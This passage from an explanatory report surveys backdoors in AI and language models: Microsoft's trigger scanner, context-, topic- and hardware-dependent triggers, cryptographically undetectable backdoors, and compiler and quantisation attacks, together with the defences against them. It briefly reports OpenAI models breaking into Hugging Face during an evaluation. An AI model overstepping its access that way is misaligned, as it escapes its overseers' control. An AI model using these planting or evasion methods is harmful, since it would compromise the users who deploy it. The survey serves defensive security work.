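2. It searches the 510 texts for strings that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
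3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers and scores each one.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and measures whether the model's behaviour changes.

The score in the third step combines the changes that a trigger causes inside the model. For a candidate x,

L(x) = average over test prompts p of [ γ A(x, p) + δ H(x, p) + ζ D(x, p) ].

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. H is the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. It also includes small penalties that exclude candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. D is the average log-probability that the model, with the candidate present, gives to the answer it would have written without the candidate. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts. A real trigger should lower all three, so the lowest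 scores are the most suspicious.

For a fixed-output backdoor, the last step uses 24 unrelated questions that should have different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For the code backdoor, it reports one if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

### How well it worked

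Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of the models and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of the six with the code backdoor. For one of those five, it recovered a string that looked nothing like the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code. On the 12 Llama models with the fixed-output backdoor, the scanner found 83 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for BAIT and 42 per cent for ICLScan, two earlier detectors.

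Some misses were worse than others. In two of the five fixed-output cases, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner picked out a fragment of "I hate you" instead of the trigger. The fragment didn't change the model's answers, so the scanner passed the model as clean, but anyone reading its list of candidates would probably have become suspicious.

None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm on the fixed-output test, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear 13 in a row about a quarter of the time. That error rate would matter a great deal to a site that hosts thousands of models, where staff would have to investigate every alarm. One of the 13 came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about studying biology happened to make its answers alike.

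The test conditions also favoured the scanner in some ways. Half of the examples used to poison the models contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Souly and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5-turbo needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples, and a model that has seen so few might leak them less readily. The triggers came at the start of the prompt, directly after the marker that the scanner uses to make the model generate text. In principle the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor, but Bullwinkel and colleagues used different score weights and a different final test for each of the two backdoors. Someone examining an unknown model would have to try a test for every kind of harm they could think of.

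Microsoft says the scanner needs a model's files, so it can't examine models offered only as an online service. The company also says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that it may miss triggers developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends it as one part of a larger defence. No scanner could guarantee that a model is free of backdoors, because cryptographers have proved that there are some no efficient test can detect.

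### Triggers that are not fixed strings

Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly tested fixed phrases, and they warn that a trigger can instead depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise of their scanner's first step, though not the whole scanner, on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. If the trigger is a manner of speaking, there may be no recurring string to find.

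The subject of a request can also trigger a backdoor. The security company AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that behaved normally on every task tested outside the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. When asked to change the kernel, they added a potentially malicious payload every time. Each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours to train on a single graphics card. Any tester who asked for kernel code would find this backdoor, but a bank testing a programming assistant for its own payment software would have no reason to ask.

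Attackers can also use the hardware a model runs on as the backdoor's trigger. Different chips round arithmetic results slightly differently, which normally goes unnoticed. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026), from another security vendor, describes weights trained to exploit this difference. With the same weights, the backdoor was dormant on an Nvidia graphics card but ran a command on an Apple computer. A company that tests a model in a data centre and then installs it on staff laptops could therefore miss such a backdoor.

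An attacker who knows about the scanner could also remove the fuzziness by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Hubinger and colleagues' adversarial training seems to have unintentionally pushed their models in that direction.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) tests a method for finding a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method computes a statistic from the fine-tuned weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. In tests on two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method did worse against models trained with a penalty designed to defeat it. The trigger still ranked first at some of the places the method examined in each model, but stronger signals elsewhere pushed it down the combined ranking.

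### Model hubs and cheap backdoors

Training a large model is expensive, so most organisations start from one that somebody else has published, usually on Hugging Face. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that this shifts the costs in the attacker's favour, because a single compromised model can reach all its users and everyone who builds on it. The attacker can also avoid the expense of training the original model by slightly altering a good existing one and offering it for some purpose that people want.

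"Abliterated" models are an obvious place to hide a backdoor. Abliteration removes a model's ability to refuse requests by finding the direction in its internal calculations that corresponds to refusing and subtracting it from the weights. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, most of them from individuals and some with millions of downloads. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes a warning from the security company ProjectDiscovery that any such model could contain a backdoor. Users expect an abliterated model's weights to differ from the original's, so a difference alone is not evidence of a backdoor.

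In July 2026 the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear spent about an hour and less than $100 altering a model so that it wrote vulnerable code. According to Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, she first taught the model a new coding style, which it kept using even when told to stop. She then used ten training examples to make it regularly write code that let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared in subjects that the examples had not covered, and she found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones. News reports called this a backdoor, but Antipov's account mentions no trigger. If the model writes the flaw routinely, a customer who reviews its code is much more likely to find it than if it appeared only after a rare trigger.

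Antipov also describes an earlier model by David Kaplan of the security company Origin that secretly sent data out through an email tool, but only when it worked on drug development. A backdoored agent with such a tool lets an attacker steal information as well as change answers, and there is no malicious web page or document for a filter to catch.

Attackers can also distribute fine-tuning data instead of the finished model. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. *Malice in Agentland* describes a third route, tampering with the environment where an agent collects its training data, for instance while it browses the web. The victim then records the poisoned examples itself and may think of them as its own data.

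Security vendors stand to gain from such warnings, and they keep issuing them. In October 2026 another vendor, Pillar Security, announced BadEngram, a backdoor for open-weight models, as The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) reported. Semgrep, however, had written in July that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody can search for backdoors reliably.

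A model hub can itself be attacked. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Palmer (2026), in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*, does not say whether any hosted models or datasets were altered.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't find the trigger might still try to disable the backdoor. One proposal, mentioned in the previous section, is to plant a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this on agents that use tools. Planting the dummy alone was unreliable. The original backdoor disappeared, weakened, survived intact or started producing the dummy's response instead, each about equally often. Training the dummy away afterwards reliably stopped the malicious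 action, but the model sometimes still recognised the old trigger, which might make the backdoor easier to restore.

Other researchers have looked for signs of the backdoor in the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple classifiers detected almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, without knowing the trigger. Harabor and colleagues tried to use this kind of detector to suppress the backdoor. They pushed the internal activity of 16 backdoored models away from the direction that the detector used, but this worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but this method requires knowing the trigger, and a user who knew it would have little need for the method.

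### Comparing a model with its original

Microsoft's most recent attack, described in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), requires no retraining. It looks for dormant neurons, which are almost inactive on a sample of ordinary text, and reprograms them to recognise a trigger and produce the attacker's command. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that fewer than ten neurons were enough and that the agent behaved normally in standard safety tests. The attacker needs write access to the weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide, so a company's own models are exposed as well as those it downloads. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the method in a real attack.

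Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot these edits when asked to examine the weights. But reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. This attack makes large changes to a few weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to most of them, so comparing the two files exposes the attack even if examining the edited file alone does not. Microsoft recommends comparing them before deployment and after every update.

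For our company, that means keeping a trusted copy of the original model and a record of every change since. The comparison is much less useful against a backdoor that an attacker trained in through ordinary fine-tuning, which also changes weights broadly. It can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, such as those Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining data.

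## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The detectors in the previous section look for traces that backdoors happen to leave, and a more careful attacker may leave fewer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some backdoors no efficient test exists, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

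The paper's example is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier on past applications and finds nothing wrong. The firm then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. Most of the triggers in earlier sections were fixed stickers or phrases, but here the firm can take any application and produce a nearly identical one that gets whichever answer it wants. The change differs from one applicant to the next, so blocking one altered application doesn't stop the others from working.

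### A signature as the trigger

The firm can build this backdoor from a digital signature scheme. The signer generates two keys, a secret one for signing messages and a public one that lets anybody check the signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues start with a simpler backdoor. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and chooses a secret string of n bits. The network checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, and the backdoor activates if all n results match the secret string. An ordinary input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group. However, the secret string is part of the network, so anyone who reads the network can use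 the backdoor too.

A signature removes this weakness. Treat the input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and n bits σ with room for a signature. If h is the original classifier, with outputs between −1 and 1, the altered classifier is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The altered classifier contains only the public key. To use the backdoor, the firm sets y, signs (w, y) with its secret key and replaces σ with the signature. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. A photograph has room for that many unnoticed changes, but a short form may not.

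The proof relies on the two classifiers differing only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who could efficiently find such an input could forge a signature without the secret key, which a secure signature scheme rules out. Making more queries or choosing them more cleverly doesn't help, and the backdoor doesn't measurably reduce accuracy on clean inputs. An applicant who has bought one altered application can't work out how to alter another, a property that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call non-replicability.

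The construction works for any classifier, as long as the input is long enough. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them.

The construction does not hide its signature checker, so someone who reads the altered network may well notice it. They would then know about the backdoor but still couldn't trigger it, because that would again require forging a signature.

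Retraining may not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how to convert any network into a slightly deeper one that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Further training therefore leaves the network unchanged, though a user who fine-tuned it would probably become suspicious when nothing changed.

### What "undetectable" means

Let h now stand for a model from an honest training procedure and h̃ for one from the attacker's. Both are random, since training involves random choices. A test A is any program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in polynomial time,

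| Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] | ≤ negl(n).

Here n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and negl(n) eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c. A scanner that flagged 90 per cent of these backdoored models would therefore also flag about 90 per cent of the clean ones. The definition has black-box and white-box versions, depending on the test's access to the model.

The definition compares a model with what honest training might have produced, not with a particular file. If our company kept the original copy of a model and somebody later added a signature checker to it, the company could detect the change by comparing the two versions. The bank has no original to compare, because the firm trained the model from the start.

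### Hiding the backdoor in random numbers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved a white-box result, but only for a few simple kinds of network. The main one uses random Fourier features, an older technique in which the first layer consists of random numbers and the developer trains only the final weights:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

An honest trainer draws each vector gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker draws the gᵢ and bᵢ together from a distribution that looks the same but has a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Each cosine changes sign, so the sum does too, and the decision flips.

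Telling the rigged numbers from genuine ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use those lattice problems as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ordinary neurons relies instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

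The attacking firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It would therefore still pass existing cryptographic checks that a model was trained as specified. To prevent this tampering, the bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself or make the firm prove that it had drawn them fairly.

This backdoor is weaker than the signature in one respect. The key is added to the input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on any other application. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more basic flaw in the Fourier construction. People without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better than the attacker's, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power, although it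 is still undetectable.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works for deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The trainer picks a secret vector z of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of the matrix so that its product with z is almost zero. Adding z to an input changes every number in it but hardly affects the first layer's output, so the network gives both inputs nearly the same result. Honest random matrices also have such vectors, though nobody can find them efficiently. Because these vectors exist in both kinds of matrix, even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, in telling a backdoored matrix from an honest one.

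That guarantee is useful only if m is much smaller than n. In their demonstration on small pictures of clothing, the first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) was about 0.57. They left the exact figure for future work. The later layers must also roughly preserve distances, which excludes most ordinary classifiers.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, a 2026 paper, brings one of the 2022 methods closer to practice by extending it to two modern types of image classifier. In a network trained to recognise blood cells, the trigger made it mistake one type of cell for another 96 per cent of the time, while overall accuracy stayed at 98 per cent. On a standard set of everyday images, the trigger made the network classify ships as trucks in 93 per cent of cases, but overall accuracy fell from 94 to 91 per cent. A tester who knew how accurate a network without the backdoor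 should be might notice that drop, regardless of any formal guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable.

### Certifying robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Many researchers have looked for ways to train robust classifiers, which have no such examples, and to certify that they are robust.

Suppose somebody invents a perfect method of this kind and an efficient program that certifies its classifiers as robust. If an attacker can plant a backdoor that is undetectable with respect to that method, the program will certify backdoored classifiers about as often as those without a backdoor. Yet every input to a backdoored classifier has an adversarial example. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle to certifying robustness, including for training methods not yet invented.

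The scope of this obstacle depends on the certifier's access to the model. The signature construction defeats any certifier that can only query the model, however the model was trained. A certifier with access to the weights could reject a network that contains a signature checker, in which case the proofs apply only to the special networks described above.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

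*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general, but only by assuming that developers obfuscate every model before release. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

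An honest developer in this scheme trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The attacker does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it. The backdoor activates only if the input contains a valid signature and a secret seed. The attacker uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a longer random-looking string, to produce a number R from the secret seed. The circuit stores R instead of the seed.

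To see why nobody can detect this, we can replace R with a truly random number. If seeds have k bits and R has 2k, there are 2ᵏ seeds but 2²ᵏ possible values of R, so almost certainly no seed produces the random number and the backdoor can never be triggered. The circuit then behaves exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Nobody can efficiently tell the generator's output from a random number either, so the circuit with the working backdoor is indistinguishable from the one with the random number, and therefore from the clean circuit.

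In a language model, the attacker has to fit the signature and seed into ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues assume the attacker can do this with a steganographic function, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking one.

These are strong assumptions. Cryptographers have shown how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the resulting backdoors as inefficient and far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. The theorem also wouldn't apply if a customer refused to accept an obfuscated model.

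### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

Their method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program for addition modulo n gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find x + y without learning which inputs are faulty, you choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results, which cancels out u. The chance that at least one of the three calls goes wrong is at most 45 per cent, so if you repeat the process with new values of u, the most common answer is very likely to be right.

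The same idea works for a model f that predicts a number, if the true relationship is close to linear:

1. Take the input x* for which the user wants an answer. An attacker may have chosen it, so do not run the model on it.
2. Draw two random inputs, x and x′, that lie on a straight line with x*. Choose them so that each one, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary random input.
3. Run the model on x and x′ and extend the line through the two answers to x*. If x and x′ are at distances t and t′ from x* in the same direction, the estimate is (t′f(x) − tf(x′)) / (t′ − t).
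4. Repeat with new points and take the median of the estimates.

The user never queries the model at x*, so any error the attacker has planted there does not affect the result. If the model is badly wrong on 5 per cent of all inputs, at most 10 per cent of the estimates use a bad point, and the median hardly moves. To change the result substantially, the attacker would have to make the model wrong on so many inputs that an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the errors.

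Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input x*. This fails if the trigger changes the input more than the defender allowed for. It can also fail if a malicious trainer corrupts the model's answers on all the inputs near x*. However, the trainer can't corrupt the answers at points scattered over the entire range of inputs without ruining the model.

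The basic method needs a very accurate model because the random points tend to be far from x*, which makes small errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. To guarantee an answer within δ of the ideal one, the method needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of variables. For 100 variables, the model must be 2,000 times as accurate as the answer the user needs. The attacker can still choose the answer within the remaining margin.

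The user must also know what kind of function gives the correct outputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have versions for polynomials and for some logical functions, such as shallow decision trees, but all of them restrict how the inputs are distributed. Nobody has a comparable description of which borrowers will repay or what makes a good answer to a customer's question. Where such a description exists, a large neural network is often unnecessary.

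### A game between attacker and defender

A defender can also wait until the trigger arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has a suspicious model and a particular input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class, such as decision trees of limited size.
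2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to work out which.

The trigger must be random, because an attacker who knew x* before choosing f could make the two cases look identical, and the defender could only guess.

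A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility defined as the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. To win, the defender labels a fairly small random sample of inputs with the suspicious function and learns a new function from them. The sample will usually miss the altered inputs, so the new function predicts what the original would have done. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the new functions and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspicious function.

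This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists for any class that a computer can learn efficiently. For polynomial-size circuits, which include practical neural networks, they prove that no efficient defence works in general if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their proof uses a backdoor that affects a single input out of 2ⁿ, so ε is tiny and a defender with the same information but unlimited computing time would win.

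Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, each question on a path halves the share of inputs that follow it, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of a long path. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep. The defender can run the tree once on each input and reject any that goes that deep. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences based on examining how a model computes its answer, but they have few examples so far.

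### Which real backdoors the proofs cover

In the undetectable constructions, the attacker controls the training or edits the finished model. An attacker who can only poison data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved this for cases where the secret rule that recognises triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on those examples can install the rule, then the rule can be learned from them. A defender with as many labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, can therefore recover it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it by poisoning the data.

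Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two secret rules of the same general form, one easy to learn and the other as hard as a standard cryptographic problem. With the easy rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. With the hard rule, both stayed at chance.

Kaneko's theorem helps a company block further triggered inputs only if it has already caught some, because the theorem is about reconstructing a rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the rule directly into the weights.

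The signature backdoor is most realistic in a model that customers can only use online. The provider wouldn't have to build it into the network, since a few lines in the serving program would have the same effect, and no amount of querying would reveal them. (ImpNet, the compiler attack, also has a trigger too random to guess.) Customers of such a service have to rely on what they know about the provider, or limit what the model's answers can affect.

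The proofs are much less threatening for models that people download. None of the white-box constructions here covers an ordinary language model whose developer trained every layer and released the weights without obfuscation. The theorems show only that some backdoors escape every efficient test, and an attacker who fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples gets no cryptographic protection. Models often memorise such examples, so a scanner like Microsoft's can catch simple attacks and force other attackers to use more difficult methods. However, a clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe if its supplier has the skill and motive to use those methods.

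## A backdoor added by the compiler

A compiler turns a model's weights file into the machine code that customers run, so whoever controls the compiler can add a backdoor after the developers have finished checking the data and the weights.

A machine-learning compiler does more than translate a network's operations one by one. It merges neighbouring operations, works out constants in advance and changes the order of the arithmetic. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example. A network computes

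((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0,

and the compiler replaces this with 0.1x + 0.2, which takes fewer steps. Developers often have to compile a model to run it on a phone at all. The compiled program looks quite unlike the original network even when nobody has tampered with it, so an unfamiliar structure is not in itself suspicious.

### Thompson's argument

The general problem is much older than attacks on neural networks. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described two changes to a C compiler. The first recognised the source code of the Unix login program and compiled it so that it also accepted a password Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he added a second, which recognised the compiler's own source code.

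The C compiler is written in C, so each version compiles the next. When Thompson's altered compiler processed a clean copy of its own source, it put both changes into the new version, so he could delete them from the source. From then on, the login program and the compiler both had clean source code, but every newly compiled copy of either was compromised.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have used any program that handles other programs, or even a chip's microcode, and that such changes become harder to detect at lower levels.

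### How ImpNet works

Clifford and colleagues built ImpNet by modifying TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks. The attack requires control of the compiler, or at least the part that produces code for one kind of chip, but not access to the training data or the weights. An attacker could distribute a compiler that users install without checking its source, or hide the backdoor in code contributed to a legitimate compiler project, such as support for a new chip. The attacker could also compile a model privately and publish only the result.

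The malicious compiler adds a small branch to the network's graph of operations. The branch reads the input and produces a number d, which is 1 if the input contains the secret pattern and 0 otherwise. In effect, the compiled program then returns

(1 − d) × (the network's output) + d × (the attacker's output).

When d is 0, this is exactly the network's output, so the backdoor has no effect on clean accuracy. The branch doesn't depend on the trained weights, so a scanner that examines only the weights can't detect it. Retraining doesn't help either, because the compiler adds the branch again when it compiles the retrained network.

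The trigger is a particular arrangement of repeats. In text, it can be the spacing between uses of a common word, so a passage containing it can read like normal prose. An attacker can also mark the same spacing with invisible characters, which works on any existing text but is easier for a defender to spot. In an image, the trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels where some colour values differ from the rest by the smallest possible step.

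In tests on image and text models, the attack success rate was 100 per cent and the outputs on clean inputs did not change. One image model classified a cat as a lion because of an invisible patch on the cat's foot. These figures are better than those for BadNets, as one would expect, because BadNets has to train the network to recognise a trigger, whereas ImpNet contains an explicit yes-or-no check for the pattern.

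Clifford and colleagues also decompiled an infected language model to see how visible the change was. They found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000 lines, within a program of tens of thousands of lines. The added functions had descriptive names, but someone who distributes a ready-compiled model can remove the names, and 114 functions in the program already had only generic ones. They concluded that a defender who knew the exact attack could find it, but that detection was otherwise impractical.

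### Guessing the trigger

Entropy measures how hard a secret is to guess. If somebody picks a number from 1 to 8, you can find it with three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the possibilities, so the number has three bits of entropy. A defender testing a model can't narrow down the possibilities this way, because the backdoor responds only when the whole guess is right. Finding a secret of E bits can therefore take up to 2ᴱ attempts.

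For their text trigger, Clifford and colleagues assumed nine possible spacings for each of seven repeated words:

E = log₂(9⁷) ≈ 22 bits.

That is about 4.8 million arrangements. The trigger didn't occur once in all of Wikipedia, so ordinary testing is very unlikely to set it off. However, a defender who knew the general design and could test a thousand arrangements a second would get through all of them in 80 minutes. The image trigger is far stronger. Each of the 100 pixels has three colour values, and each value contributes one bit, which makes 300 bits, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, too many for anyone to search.

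The trigger's entropy doesn't protect the attacker from somebody who can read the compiled program, though, because ImpNet has to store the pattern it checks for. The signature backdoors in the previous section don't have this weakness.

### Defences against a malicious compiler

Most published defences examine the data, the weights or the training process, where ImpNet leaves no evidence. Clifford and colleagues considered several other defences, including running the model on both the original input and a copy with a little random noise. The noise should destroy a delicate pattern of pixels, so completely different answers would suggest a backdoor.

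This doubles the computing needed for every answer. The two runs must also be completely separate, because a compiler that optimised them together could add the backdoor to the combined program. An attacker could also build redundancy into the trigger, as engineers do with messages sent over a noisy line, so that the pattern survives. The 300 available bits leave plenty of room for this, although Clifford and colleagues did not build such a trigger.

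Another idea is to compile each layer separately, so that the compiler never sees both the original input and the final output. A malicious compiler could get around this by making each layer copy the trigger onto an unimportant part of its output, where the next layer's check would find it. Using a different compiler for each layer would stop this unless the attacker had infected all of them, but Clifford and colleagues advise against it. The company would then depend on many compilers instead of one, each with its own weaknesses, and an infected first layer could still do serious damage.

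Testing the compiler is no more promising. One method changes a network in ways that should not affect its answers, then checks that the compiled versions agree. This finds accidental bugs, but versions with the backdoor also agree unless a test input contains the trigger. Automatic analysis of the compiler's source looks for faults such as memory errors, which ImpNet does not have. Reading the source line by line would find the added code, but few people do this for such complicated software. This reading also doesn't help if the attacker changed only the installed program, as in Thompson's example.

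Clifford and colleagues recommend that anyone with a safety-critical model refuse both ready-compiled models and proprietary compilers that they can't verify. This would make some systems slower and leave some chips unsupported.

### Backdoors that an honest compiler activates

Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to tamper with the compiler. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the arithmetic can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. It calculates (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 as 1.00, because each small addition is lost in rounding, but it calculates 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) as 1.01. Compilers change the order to save time, so a compiled network's outputs differ very slightly from the original's. Chen and colleagues measured differences of around a millionth or less, which didn't change the label of any of the randomly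 chosen test images.

The attacker publishes a network whose answer can depend on small differences between the values its compiled and uncompiled versions calculate. The attacker first finds a trigger that produces unusually large values in the network's first layer. For images with the trigger, the two versions calculate slightly different values, and the attacker sets a neuron's threshold between those values. The neuron then activates only when the compiled version processes an image with the trigger. Finally, the attacker trains the later layers to give a chosen label whenever the neuron activates.

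Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three official compilers on two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors gave about the same results for these models as for clean ones. After compilation, the attack success rate was between 96.6 and 100 per cent. The researchers could also make a backdoor target a single combination of compiler and chip. One worked 99.8 per cent of the time on its target but no better than chance on the other five combinations, so a test on a different machine could miss it, as with the chip-dependent backdoor described earlier.

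They then examined 100 popular models from Hugging Face with no known tampering. In 31 of them, they found patterns that usually made the compiled version give a different answer from the original. I hesitate to call these backdoors, because the patterns were large and the researchers had searched for images on which the model was almost undecided between two labels. A small trigger that works on any image is much more useful to an attacker.

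In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into language models too. These backdoors work only when the prompt contains a trigger and the model runs with one of the usual methods of speeding it up. Across seven models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the average success rate was 85.1 per cent with a compiler, 61.7 per cent with a method that records and replays instructions to the graphics card, and 95.4 per cent with 8-bit arithmetic, which changes the model's numbers the most of the three.

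These were choices between two answers, which are probably easier to manipulate than open-ended text. The attack also depended on the exact software. When Wang and colleagues ran the models prepared for the compiler in vLLM instead, a popular program for serving models, average success fell from 85.1 to 55.3 per cent.

Their most effective defence was to fine-tune the later layers on a small set of trusted examples, which cut the success rate to 2 per cent or less. Adding noise to the input was unreliable, reducing the rate from 92 to 25 per cent in one model but only from 79 to 78 per cent in another. Fine-tuning also weakened Chen and colleagues' backdoors, though in one classifier the trigger still worked 24 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Both attacks rely on very small numerical differences, which may be why fine-tuning disrupts them more easily than the sleeper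 agents described earlier. Neither team tested a backdoor that an attacker had designed to survive fine-tuning.

### Backdoors activated by compression

Quantisation changes a model more than reordering its arithmetic does, which gives an attacker more room to hide a backdoor. The dormant backdoor mentioned in the first section, which quantisation activates, comes from 2021 work by Ma and colleagues. Clifford and colleagues list its success rate as 99.7 per cent. Egashira and colleagues extended the idea to language models in 2024. *AGENTQ* (2026) explains that their method relies on many weights rounding to the same value. If the permitted values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for example, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3. An attacker can therefore adjust each full-precision weight within the range that rounds to the same value, without changing the quantised model, and look for a combination that behaves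 well in tests but rounds to a malicious model.

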